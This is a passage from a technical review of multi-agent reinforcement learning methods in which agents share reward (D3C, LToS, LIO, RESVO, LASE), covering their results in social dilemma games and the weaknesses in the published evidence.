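2. It keeps the new weights for a random number of training rounds, between 5 and 10 in the grid worlds, while all agents learn from their mixed rewards.
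3. It compares its average mixed return with the average from the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its weights in the opposite direction to the shift, and further after a larger fall. If the return rose, it makes no change.

All agents run such trials at the same time, so an agent cannot tell from one trial whether its own shift or another agent's caused a fall. The average over many trials should still indicate the correct direction.

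The last step also describes the rule only when ε is small. Gemp and colleagues list an ε of 100 among their settings for Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. With that value and trials of at least five rounds, an agent would leave its weights unchanged only after a rise of 500 points or more, which is practically out of reach in Coins. Nearly every trial therefore pushes the weights away from the direction just tried, and successful trials push them slightly less. The updates still follow the gradient on average, but individual steps are mostly noise, and the rule barely resembles win-stay, lose-shift.

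### The weights that agents reached

The table lists the outcomes together with what Gemp and colleagues report about the weights.

| Game | Agents | Outcome | Weights reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess network | 4 | Total travel time close to the minimum, against 1.23 times the minimum for selfish drivers | Not reported |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | ρ falls from 1.11 to 1 | Equal, in a two-player run |
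| Trust-Your-Brother | 2 | Close to the highest return | From selfish towards the other agent's reward |
| Election | 4 | Two teams of two | 0.46 for oneself and one's teammate, 0.04 for each opponent |
| Coins | 2 | Close to the return of fully cooperative agents | Swings between selfish and sharing |
| Cleanup | 5 | Higher group and individual returns than selfish agents | Not reported |

The traffic and prisoner's dilemma results come from 1,000 runs each, and drivers that mixed their rewards also had shorter commutes than selfish ones on 1,000 randomly generated networks. The ten-player prisoner's dilemma is a mild test, since selfishness raises the total loss by only 11%. Gemp and colleagues write that the price of anarchy in this game grows without limit as the constant c shrinks. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper gives the total loss at the selfish equilibrium as n(n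 − 1)c when it is n(n − 1)c². With c squared, the price of anarchy is n/(n − 1) for every c.

In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two agents around a table, and an agent can escape only if the other moves out of its way. Neither gains anything by moving to help the other, so selfish agents block each other. As the weights used to mix their rewards shifted, the agents learned to move out of each other's way.

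The weights can end up unequal, as they do in the election. Two parties with two candidates each compete for one office, and candidates who attack a party colleague damage the whole party. After 1,000 training steps, each candidate gave its colleague's loss the same weight as its own and each opponent's loss about a tenth of that weight. If every candidate had weighted all four losses equally, the parties would no longer have competed, because the sum of the losses is the same whoever wins.

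In Coins, agents learned to cooperate, defected for a while and then cooperated again. Their weights swung back towards selfishness in the same period. This happened under various settings, and a later comparison also found D3C unstable. The two agents' weights tended to move together more than expected by chance (p = 0.018), which Gemp and colleagues interpret as a kind of reciprocity. This correlation also suggests that the weights were not just drifting with noise in the trials.

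The clearest difference between D3C and a team reward appeared in Cleanup. Agents trained on the team's total reward always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing for themselves. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned a positive return. In a simplified version of the game, D3C came close to the best return, but so did selfish agents, so that result is little evidence that D3C helps. In HarvestPatch, D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

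OpenAI mixed rewards on a hand-set schedule when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. Each agent kept 76% of its own reward at first and 20%, an equal share, by the end. D3C reached equal weights in the prisoner's dilemma without such a schedule, but there is no evidence that its weights converged in the grid worlds.

### When a lower bound does not mean a better outcome

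Ignoring the margin, the bound falls to its minimum of 1 whenever no agent's mixed loss is rising. Agents can therefore reach this minimum wherever learning has stopped, even if the outcome is bad. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game in which both agents weigh the two losses equally. The best total loss is −1, but gradient learning ends at −0.75 from 3/7 of random starting points. Changing the weights cannot help because both agents already minimize the same loss.

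In a second example, about fairness, player 1 picks x and loses x², while player 2 picks y and loses y² − 1.1x². Selfish players both choose 0 and lose nothing. A larger x hurts player 1 slightly less than it helps player 2, so agents that minimized the total loss would raise x forever. D3C agents stopped at losses of 1.08 and −1.16, with weights in a ratio of about 11 to 10. Gemp and colleagues count this as a success because it avoids unlimited inequality. But the total loss fell by only 0.08, and player 1 did much worse than if both had stayed selfish.

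### What agents must share, and whether refusing pays

With exact gradients, an agent needs to know how the others' losses depend on everyone's strategies. The version based on trials requires much less information. Each agent broadcasts its reward at every step, along with the weights others should give that reward, but does not share its policy. Gemp and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently in very large groups. The scheme also assumes the broadcasts are truthful, so an agent that exaggerated its losses could get more help than it should.

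Refusing to mix leaves a player worse off in the paper's prisoner's dilemma, where each player decides separately how to treat each of the others. Suppose one of three players keeps its whole loss and learns only from that. The other two carry none of its loss, so they cooperate with each other and defect on the refuser. By the paper's formulas, the refuser then loses 2.5 and the other two lose 1.5 each. All three would lose 2 if nobody mixed and 1.33 if everybody did. This result depends on the others being able to exclude the refuser. In Cleanup, a clean river makes apples grow for everyone, so an agent may well gain by refusing to mix.

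A dishonest participant can profit even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player in the two-player version hands over half of its loss, ignores the half it receives, and defects. The honest player still picks 1/2. The cheat loses 0.25, compared with 0.5 under honest mixing, and the honest player loses 1.25. If the honest player responds by keeping its whole loss, it will still pick 1/3, because it cannot hand back what the cheat gave it. The cheat will then lose 0.44. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can always force its losses on another, because their agents have no stage at which they can negotiate or decline.

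### The least sharing that resolves a dilemma

D3C puts almost no pressure on agents to share as little as possible. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the least sharing that resolves a dilemma. Their agents sign a binding contract before the game that fixes how each divides its reward, in a table like D3C's. The contract resolves the dilemma if it makes cooperating every agent's better choice whatever the others do. The game's self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep under a contract that resolves the dilemma.

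In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. If both players keep a share s of their own reward and give the rest to each other, cooperating loses a player s and returns 3(1 − s), so a player does better by cooperating when s is below 3/4. At that threshold, each player's altruism weight, the weight on its partner's reward relative to its own, is 1/3.

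The price of anarchy measures how much a group would gain from cooperating, while the self-interest level measures how hard it is to make cooperation worthwhile for each member. A dilemma can therefore be worse by the price of anarchy but easier to resolve. If cooperating gave the partner 9 instead of 3, selfishness would cut the group's reward to a ninth instead of a third, but the players could keep up to 90% of their rewards, instead of 75%, and still cooperate. In the Braess network, selfishness adds only 23% to travel times, but the even split is stable only if drivers keep less than about 31% of their rewards, which is not far above an equal share of 25%.

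The next table gives the published levels. The two grid-world estimates are the thresholds from the later experiments of Willis and colleagues.

| Game | Agents | Equal share | Most that each agent can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chicken | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating helps both others | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
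| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating helps one other | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Harvest | 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

In the second three-player game, each player helps the next one in a circle. Players who must share equally with everyone can keep only 0.60 of their own rewards. They can keep 0.75 if each shares only with the player whose help it needs, because giving rewards to the third player does not encourage that help. D3C's rows also allow this kind of targeted sharing, as the election shows.

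In every case in the table, agents can keep more than an equal share, but D3C's agents moved all the way to equal weights in the prisoner's dilemma. This was no further than they needed to go, because moves in their version of the game vary by degree. A player with an altruism weight of λ picks x = λ/(1 + λ), so only a weight of 1 gives the optimum of 1/2. However, a weight of 0.5 removes 89% of the avoidable loss.

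Willis and colleagues give an example in which players must share more of their rewards to reach full cooperation than to reach partial cooperation. Players pay into a fund that multiplies small contributions by more than large ones, then divides the proceeds equally. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, for instance, they contribute nothing if they keep more than 75% of their rewards, contribute in part between 50% and 75%, and contribute everything below 50%.

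Cleanup is the only grid world that both groups studied, but without D3C's final weights for it, we can't tell whether D3C's agents shared more of their rewards than necessary. Sharing too much may worsen performance. Agents that first learned Harvest or Cleanup alone and then trained together did best at the self-interest level, better than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the credit assignment problem is the cause.

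The Cleanup threshold also depends on the cut-off chosen for statistical significance. The average collective return was 4,613 at a share of 0.25 and 4,173 at 0.29. With five runs each, the difference had a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.1 and so chose 0.25, but the conventional cut-off of 0.05 would have given 0.29.

Both estimates define full cooperation as the best return that the agents learned. In Harvest this is well short of the best possible return, because one agent alone collected more apples than seven cooperating agents did together. Under a team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle. The price of anarchy compares equilibria with the best possible outcome, and by that measure much of the loss remained even when agents shared enough reward to end the dilemma.

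## Agents that learn how much reward to share with each other

D3C gives each agent one row of shares, which changes slowly over training and does not depend on what is happening in the game. But an agent may need its neighbours' cooperation only at some moments, so LToS (learning to share) and RESVO (learning roles with emergent social value orientations) train neural networks that set the shares during play. LToS agents set them to raise the group's total reward, whereas each RESVO agent tries to raise its own extrinsic reward.

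### Sharing between neighbours

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents LToS, which is designed for groups such as a city's traffic signals. Each agent is a node in a network and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Its extrinsic reward depends only on its own actions and theirs.

Agent i divides its reward between itself and its neighbours in fractions that add up to 1. If wⱼᵢ is the fraction that agent j passes to agent i, then

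effective rewardᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · rⱼ

where the sum covers agent i and its neighbours. As in D3C, sharing leaves the group's total reward unchanged.

Each agent has two policies. A high-level policy turns its observation into the fractions it will pass on. A low-level policy takes the observation, together with the fractions that others are passing to the agent, and picks an action. Training alternates between the two levels:

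1. The agents exchange fractions, act, and pass on their rewards accordingly.
2. The low-level policy learns to estimate the future effective reward of each action, given the fractions received.
3. Each agent calculates how its estimate would change if a neighbour passed it slightly more, and sends this slope back to that neighbour.
4. The high-level policy shifts its fractions towards the recipients with the highest slopes.

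The full derivative of the group's return also includes the fractions' effect on what the neighbours learn and therefore how they act later. CoPO follows this meta-gradient, but Yi and colleagues leave it out because it takes too much computation. LToS can still learn without it, because the low-level policy takes the fractions as an input and a neighbour can respond to a change immediately. However, the update ignores any benefit from changing what a neighbour learns.

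### LToS in three games

The smallest test is a prisoner's dilemma in a corridor. Two agents start on either side of a central goal, and each has another goal at its own end. Reaching any goal gives 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If both run for the centre, they collide and each wins half the time, averaging about 0.5 points. If each walks to its own end, both earn almost 1.

Selfish agents went for the central goal, while LToS agents quickly learned to go to the ends. Early in training, one LToS agent gave all its reward to the other. The giver then gained nothing by taking the central goal, and the recipient, which collected both rewards, did best when both agents reached a goal. Agents with fixed equal shares also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the main benefit of learning the shares in this game was faster learning.

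In Jungle, 20 agents move around a field with 12 sources of food. An agent gets 1 point for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, but the victim loses 4. Each agent shares reward with the three agents nearest to it, which change as it moves. The traffic test uses a simulated grid of 36 intersections and a real network of 33 intersections in Shenzhen. Each signal loses reward in proportion to the queues at its own intersection.

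The table gives averages over five training runs. The last row is a rough estimate by Yi and colleagues of the best possible result.

| Method | Jungle: reward per step | Grid: red lights per vehicle and intersection | Shenzhen: red lights per vehicle and intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| Selfish, sees neighbours' observations | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Same, with fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
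| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated best | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Much of the improvement over plain selfish learning comes from letting agents see their neighbours' observations. The second row is the fair comparison for LToS, because LToS's low-level policy uses the same network. Learned sharing closed 60% to 71% of the gap between that row and the estimated best.

Fixed shares achieved far less, although Yi and colleagues searched for the best fixed value in Jungle and traffic. CoPO's experiments didn't include this comparison with a well-chosen constant, so LToS gives better evidence that learning the weights can be worthwhile. However, the fixed shares were the same for every agent and never changed, so the results don't show whether LToS gained more from letting shares differ between agents or from letting them change over time.

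In Jungle, a fixed share can leave agents with a reason to attack. Yi and colleagues initially had agents keep half of their reward and pass a sixth to each of three neighbours. An attack earns the attacker 2 and the victim loses 4, so if the attacker is one of the victim's neighbours, its effective reward changes by 0.5 · 2 − 4/6, or 0.33. Eating gives 0.5, so an agent near food should eat, but one with nothing to eat still gains by attacking. Agents would have to keep less than 40% of their reward for such an attack to lower the attacker's effective reward. If the attacker isn't among the victim's three closest neighbours, it bears none of the loss.

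In the traffic grid, most signals kept less of their reward in the two peak periods, and least in the second, when cars arrived twice as fast as in the first. Signals at the edge of the grid kept very different shares from those inside it, and the inner signals differed more from one another at peak times. All the agents started by keeping 80%, so these differences were learned rather than drawn from a distribution or built in. They emerged because some positions and times required more cooperation than others.

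### Paying others to change

Because LToS has a group objective, it does not explain why an agent that maximizes only its own reward would give any away. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed an answer with LIO, the predecessor of RESVO. An LIO agent rewards other agents for behavior that will bring it more extrinsic reward later.

Each LIO agent has an incentive function, a network that takes its observation and the others' actions and outputs a payment to every other agent. The payments are amounts of reward rather than fractions, with a ceiling of 2 or 3 points depending on the game. Training has four steps:

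1. The agents play an episode and receive their extrinsic rewards plus the payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own extrinsic return in that second episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first.

The order matters because a reward given to another agent has no visible effect until the recipient has learned from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards that come later in the same episode. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary agents a "give reward" action, some learned to use it well, but the results varied greatly between runs.

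LIO penalizes an agent for the reward it gives away only when training its incentive function, not when training its policy. It therefore adds to the total reward that the agents' policies learn from, whereas LToS only redistributes it.

Yang and colleagues introduced a game called Escape Room to test this. In the three-player version, two players must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the third can leave through a door and collect 10 points. The best possible total is therefore 8. Selfish agents either stayed where they were or all went for the door, while groups of LIO agents came close to 8. In two-player Cleanup on small maps of 7-by-7 and 10-by-10 cells, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of a single program trained to control both agents for their joint reward.

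In Escape Room, the agent at the door kept giving the others reward for pulling the lever. By the end of training, the agents at the lever gave the one at the door almost no reward, because doing so reduced their own reward and achieved nothing.

An agent with a self-interested incentive function can also exploit the recipient of its incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but when one LIO agent trained with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated while the LIO agent defected. Defecting gains a player only 1 point, so any incentive above 1 is enough to make a player cooperate. The ordinary learner's extrinsic reward fell to −3, worse than under mutual defection, and LIO gives recipients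 no way to refuse an incentive.

### Roles in RESVO

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) combines LIO's update order with sharing fractions of reward. Each RESVO agent has an orientation function that maps its observation and the others' actions to sharing ratios between 0 and 1. The recipients update their policies first, and the agent then adjusts its orientation function to raise its own extrinsic reward.

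RESVO treats these ratios as a description of roles, such as cleaner and harvester. An agent's role depends on the ratios it receives, because they determine which rewards it learns to pursue. The ratios it gives other agents affect what they pursue.

For example, suppose the three agents in Escape Room settle on the following made-up shares. Agents 1 and 2 pull the lever, and agent 3 leaves through the door.

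| Share of the reward of | Passed to agent 1 | Passed to agent 2 | Passed to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If all goes well, the extrinsic rewards are −1, −1 and 10. The first column gives agent 1 an effective reward of −0.4 − 0.4 + 2 = 1.2. Agent 2 also gets 1.2 and agent 3 gets 5.6, for a total of 8 across the three agents. If agent 1 stays put instead, the door remains shut and the other two lose 1 point each for moving, so agent 1's effective reward is −0.6. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to pull the lever, whereas a selfish agent would earn −1 for pulling it and 0 for staying put.

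The first two columns are identical, so agents 1 and 2 have the same objective. Agent 3 puts more weight on its own reward. The matrix therefore has rank 2. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column can be built by scaling and adding the others. If every entry were one third, all the columns would be the same and the rank would be 1.

RESVO uses the rank of the matrix to control the number of roles. A constraint in training pushes the matrix towards a preset rank, with 1 for a single role and a higher number for a division of labour. Read as altruism weights, columns that are multiples of one another rank all outcomes in the same order, so at rank 1 every agent effectively has the same goal. For instance, if every agent passed 20% of its reward to each lever-puller and 60% to the agent at the door, all three would want the highest total reward, even though the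 agent at the door would get three times as much of it as each lever-puller.

But agents with different goals do not necessarily take on different jobs. The matrix has the highest possible rank when each agent keeps its whole reward, and such a selfish group fails in Escape Room. Agents can also divide labour when the rank is only 1. In the experiments of Gemp and colleagues, Cleanup agents with a team reward all had the same goal, yet they always split into three harvesters and two cleaners. A higher rank may still help by making it clear which agent should do which job, since agents with identical goals have to settle this by chance.

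The ratios can change at every step, and an agent whose role kept changing would struggle to learn any job well. RESVO therefore gives each agent's role to its policy as an input and adds a training term that raises the mutual information between roles and behaviour, which measures how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its role. With two equally likely roles, it is 1 bit if an observer can always tell an agent's role from its behaviour, about 0.53 bits if the observer is right 90% of the time, and 0 if behaviour is unrelated to role. The term ties each role to a recognizable way of acting, so an agent cannot change roles without also changing what it does, which makes frequent switching less likely.

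The main text of *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* says the reward-sharing ratios lie between 0 and 1, but an appendix lists ranges of −3 to 3 and −2 to 2, the same sizes as LIO's caps on incentive rewards, so it is unclear which ranges the experiments used. A ratio of 2 credits the recipient with twice what the giver earned, and a negative ratio makes the recipient lose when the giver gains. If the experiments used the wider ranges, RESVO agents could share reward in ways that neither LToS nor D3C allows.

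### Four ways to set the weights

RESVO was tested in the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player Escape Room and both Cleanup maps, and compared with LToS, D3C, LIO and ROMA, which learns roles for agents with a shared team reward. The table compares the four methods with adjustable weights or payments.

| Method | What an agent passes on | Outer objective | Shares depend on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
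| D3C | Fractions that add up to 1 | A smaller estimated loss from selfishness | No |
| LToS | Fractions that add up to 1, to neighbours only | The group's return | Yes |
| LIO | Extra reward up to a ceiling | The agent's own extrinsic return, minus a cost of giving | Yes |
| RESVO | Ratios of its reward | The agent's own extrinsic return | Yes |

The RESVO paper reports that its agents achieved stable cooperation and a stable division of labour. In its experiments, RESVO agents shared reward while they were learning to cooperate and stopped once cooperation was stable. LToS and D3C agents kept transferring reward and lost the cooperation they had reached. The paper argues that reward transfers help agents start cooperating but interfere with cooperation afterwards.

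The published evidence is less consistent than this summary suggests. On the 10-by-10 Cleanup map, RESVO agents kept sharing rewards. The designers explain LToS's failure in one place by saying that agents stopped sharing, and in another by saying that they never stopped. The weights also grow in an appendix's mathematical analysis but shrink in the experiments.

### Can cooperation outlast the sharing?

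If agents stop sharing, their effective rewards equal their extrinsic rewards again, and the original dilemma returns. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. By the test that Willis and colleagues use, both players must share at least a third of their rewards for cooperation to be each one's better choice whatever the other does. If they share less, defecting is again the better choice in any single round.

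Cooperation can survive this in two ways, the first of which is reciprocity. In Yang and colleagues' version of the game, agents see both players' previous moves, so they can punish defection. Against a partner that answers defection with defection, an agent earns −1 per round by cooperating, or 0 once and −2 from then on by defecting. Cooperating is better as long as a reward in the next round counts for more than half as much as one in the current round. Sharing would then have served a temporary purpose, much as the random weights in Baker's training got selfish agents to try reciprocity.

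The other possibility is that the agents have not had time to unlearn cooperation. A policy that has become nearly certain changes very slowly, because the agent seldom tries anything else. Suppose an agent without memory learns by gradient steps and a logistic function gives its probability of cooperating. If sharing stops and defecting starts to yield more reward than cooperating, an agent that cooperates 99% of the time takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that cooperates 90% of the time. At 99.9%, it takes 76 times as long. Training could easily end before cooperation visibly declined. Training for much longer with sharing switched off would help to separate the two explanations. Pairing the agents with a partner that always defects would also help, because only reciprocating agents would stop cooperating.

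Reciprocity cannot explain reward sharing in Escape Room, because the episode ends when an agent leaves, and an agent that pulled the lever has no later chance to benefit from it or to punish the one that left. If only the agent at the door shares its reward, it must give at least a tenth to each of the other two to make pulling worthwhile. With less, they would keep pulling only out of habit. LIO's results fit this calculation, since the agent at the door never stopped giving reward to the others. RESVO's continued sharing on the larger Cleanup map fits as well, because a full-time cleaner gets nothing from its work unless another agent shares the reward from apples with it.

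### What could make the weights fade

An agent that adjusts its shares to raise its own extrinsic reward has no obvious reason to reduce them once its partner cooperates. This can be checked for the same prisoner's dilemma, assuming that the players have no memory and that a share passed on comes out of the giver's effective reward, as in LToS. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' probabilities of cooperating, and β the learning rate. The meta-gradient for the share that player 1 passes on is then

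β · [4 · (p₂(1 − p₂))² − (p₁(1 − p₁))²]

The first term is the benefit from teaching the partner to cooperate. The second is a loss to player 1, because an agent that keeps less of its own reward learns to defect less and so gains less from exploiting its partner.

If both players cooperate equally often, the result is positive, so the share rises. When both cooperate 99% of the time, it still rises, but about 640 times more slowly than when both cooperate half the time. The share should therefore level off rather than fall, which agrees better with the appendix than with the experiments.

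The share does fall if the partner is much closer to always cooperating than player 1 is. With p₂ at 99% and p₁ at 90%, the second term is about 20 times as large as the first. Player 1 then learns to keep more of its reward and so exploit a partner that has almost stopped reacting. Weights that fall in this way would be a sign that cooperation is about to break down.

If the agents were cooperating stably, RESVO's fading weights must therefore have some other cause. The rank constraint and the mutual-information term also affect the ratios, and either could pull them down once the slope from the agent's own reward has become tiny. In LIO, the cost of giving explicitly pushes payments down. Yang and colleagues warn that it can push them to zero before they measurably affect the recipients. They found that agents could keep paying for the right actions if the recipients kept exploring enough,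 because there was then always some risk that the recipients would stop cooperating.

The other half of the explanation, that continued transfers destroy cooperation, is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest and Cleanup experiments, agents shared a constant fraction throughout each stage of training and reached high returns. In Gemp and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, D3C agents ended up with equal shares and cooperated. LToS agents in the traffic grid kept adjusting their shares and still did better than every other method tested.

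The cause is more likely to be instability in the weights than sharing itself. Each change in a share alters the recipient's objective, so its policy has to adapt. If the share drops too far in the meantime, defecting again earns more reward than cooperating, and the agents may unlearn cooperation. D3C's weights oscillated in this way in Coins, and cooperation rose and fell with them. Yi and colleagues reduce the problem by updating the high-level policy rarely and in small steps.

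### Comparisons by interested parties

RESVO's designers ran the comparison with LToS and D3C themselves, and earlier comparisons of this kind give reason for caution. LIO came close to the best possible total reward in Cleanup when its own designers, Yang and colleagues, tested it. When LToS's designers, Yi and colleagues, compared LIO with their method, it earned 0.00 in Jungle, and on the traffic grid its vehicles stopped at 7.74 red lights per intersection, compared with 0.90 for selfish signals. In the corridor game, LIO agents soon cooperated but could not sustain cooperation.

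Yi and colleagues also tuned the rival methods' settings, and they offer sensible reasons for these failures. LIO's incentive function has to learn which agents it is rewarding, which is hard when an agent's neighbours keep changing, and LIO is sensitive to some of its settings. A method can therefore fail badly in games it was not designed for without being worse in general. The same may apply to LToS in RESVO's tests, because Yi and colleagues built it for networks where each agent has a few neighbours, and it loses that advantage in a two-player game.

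RESVO's designers also have to know in advance how many roles a game requires, because they set the target rank themselves. Anyone who knows the rules of Escape Room or two-player Cleanup can guess the rank, but in a game with many players and an unknown best division of labour, the designers would have to try several values. This brings back some of the hand-tuning that learned weights were supposed to replace.

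### Partners from outside the training group

In these experiments, LToS and RESVO were tested only on groups of agents that had trained together, so good results may depend on reward shares and habits that suit only that group. Yi and colleagues varied the group size in Jungle from 10 to 50 agents, with food in proportion, and LToS earned between 0.71 and 0.91 per step. This shows that LToS works at different group sizes, but not that an agent trained in one group could join another.

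The design makes such a move difficult. An LToS agent's low-level policy takes as input the fraction of reward each neighbour passes to it, and a RESVO agent's policy takes the agent's role, which also depends on the others' ratios. An unfamiliar agent that doesn't announce any shares would leave these inputs empty. The LToS or RESVO agent could treat them as zero, but it may never have seen that in training.

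The LIO study comes closest to testing agents with partners they did not train with. During training on the smaller Cleanup map, Yang and colleagues paired the agent that became the harvester with three scripted partners. One cleaned the river properly, another fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and the last only moved about in the river. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester rewarded the competent cleaner significantly more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded missed shots. Its regular partner had by then become a reliable cleaner, so the harvester no longer saw failed cleaning in training and probably forgot how to distinguish it from successful cleaning.

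## Weights adjusted to each partner during play

LToS and RESVO agents use trained networks to decide how much reward to pass on. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a formula instead. At every step, their agent, LASE, estimates how much each partner's action has just helped it and gives that partner a matching share of its reward, so a partner that stops helping gets nothing from that step on.

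As in D3C, the gifts come out of the giver's own reward and act as altruism weights for the recipients. A helpful partner therefore has a stronger incentive to raise the LASE agent's reward, but the LASE agent has no stronger incentive to raise the partner's reward unless the partner gives gifts too.

### From a helpful action to a share of reward

A LASE agent has a value network, which estimates its own future extrinsic reward, Q, from what it sees and what everyone has just done. To judge partner j, the agent computes Q for j's actual action and for every other action j could have taken, keeping everyone else's actions the same. It then compares the actual value with the average it expected:

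share for j = (Q(actual) − Σ p(a) · Q(a)) / ((N − 1) · (Q_max − Q_min))

Here p(a) is the probability the agent gave to action a, N is the number of agents, and Q_max and Q_min are the values of j's best and worst actions. If the result is negative, the share is zero. No partner can receive more than 1/(N − 1) of the reward.

The agent computes the probabilities by estimating what its partner sees. One network estimates the partner's view from the agent's own view and the partner's identity number. A second network, trained on the agent's own experience to act for its own extrinsic reward, predicts what an agent with that view would do. When the prediction differs from the partner's actual action, training corrects the estimated view. The agent therefore needs to see its partners' actions, but not their rewards.

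Suppose a LASE agent is playing Cleanup with three partners, and it values one partner's options at 10 for cleaning, 6 for standing still and 4 for picking an apple. It expected these actions with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, so the average value is 5.8. If the partner cleans, the partner's share is (10 − 5.8) / (3 · 6), or 0.23. If the LASE agent eats an apple in that step, it keeps 0.77 points and the partner gets 0.23. If the partner picks an apple instead, it gets nothing.

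Under this formula, a partner's help counts only to the extent that the agent did not expect it. If the agent had been 90% sure that the partner would clean, with 5% for each alternative, the average would be 9.5 and the share would be only 0.03.

This limits how much cooperation the gifts can support. Kong and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and its partner loses 0.2. The share for a partner that cooperates is 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation. If both players were certain to cooperate, there would be no gifts, and each could gain 0.2 by defecting. Setting the change in their learning rule to zero gives a stable point where both players cooperate 83% of the time. The trained agents cooperated about 93% of the time.

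### Results in the larger games

Kong and colleagues tested LASE in this prisoner's dilemma and four grid worlds: two-player Coins and four-player versions of Cleanup, a stag hunt and a snowdrift game. They did five training runs in each environment. In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile loses 4 points, and everyone gains 6. Their Cleanup has no beams, so an agent has to walk onto the waste to remove it.

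LASE came close to the best possible total reward in the stag hunt and snowdrift games, and earned more than selfish agents in Coins and Cleanup. Agents trained on the group's total reward did better than LASE in every grid world except the stag hunt. In that game, an agent leaves the map after one catch and misses the reward from later catches, so the agents trained on group reward put off hunting for too long.

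The table shows total rewards for larger maps with eight agents, and equality scores for four-player Cleanup. "Social influence" agents earn a bonus for affecting what other agents do.

| Learner | Cleanup, 8 agents | Snowdrift, 8 agents | Equality in Cleanup, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 | 0.80 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 | 0.71 |
| Social influence | 3.5 | 207.5 | 0.89 |
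| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 | 0.55 |
| Selfish | 0.1 | 135.0 | 0.82 |
| Group's total reward | Not reported | Not reported | 0.50 |

Selfish and social-influence agents have higher equality scores than LASE in Cleanup because they all get almost no reward. In the LASE run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples. With four agents, equality cannot exceed 0.75 if one of them gets nothing, so LASE's score of 0.80 probably counts gifts as reward. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object to this kind of measurement. A gift is only a number used in training, and the cleaner still gets none of the task's own reward.

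Predicting partners' actions contributed less than the rest of the design. When Kong and colleagues instead assumed that every action was equally likely, returns fell only slightly. But the agents gave away more in all four grid worlds, and equality in Cleanup fell to 0.69.

### Defectors, selfish learners and strangers

Kong and colleagues tested whether LASE can tell partners apart by placing one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted players. The agent gave the largest share to the player that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and least to one that only went for apples.

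One LASE agent also trained with three selfish learners, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. When an agent trained on the group's reward replaced the LASE agent, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

LASE therefore protects itself well, perhaps at its partner's expense. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, neither player has a memory and the partner is a selfish learner that gives no gifts. The LASE agent always does better by defecting, while its gifts make cooperation worthwhile for the partner up to a rate of 83%. At that point, the LASE agent keeps 0.83 points per round and the partner averages zero, no more than under mutual defection. LIO agents also exploited an ordinary learner and left it even worse off. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen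 if agents could refuse gifts.

None of these experiments tests a trained LASE agent with partners it has never met. In principle, its weights should suit new partners better than a constant would. The designers fixed the formula, and training supplies the estimates of what each action is worth and what a partner is likely to do, but the weight can still change during play. If a new partner defected, a constant share would keep rewarding it, while LASE would give it nothing starting with the first harmful step.

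Two features of the design limit this advantage. The agent predicts a partner's actions partly from its identity number, so it would at first expect a stranger to behave like the previous player with that number. More importantly, the LASE agent's policy does not take the weights as an input. A gift changes the reward the recipient learns from, so it affects behaviour only if the recipient is still learning. If a trained LASE agent meets a defector whose policy is frozen, it can recognize the defection and cut that partner's share to zero, but neither agent will act differently as a result.

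### Judging others' rewards by one's own

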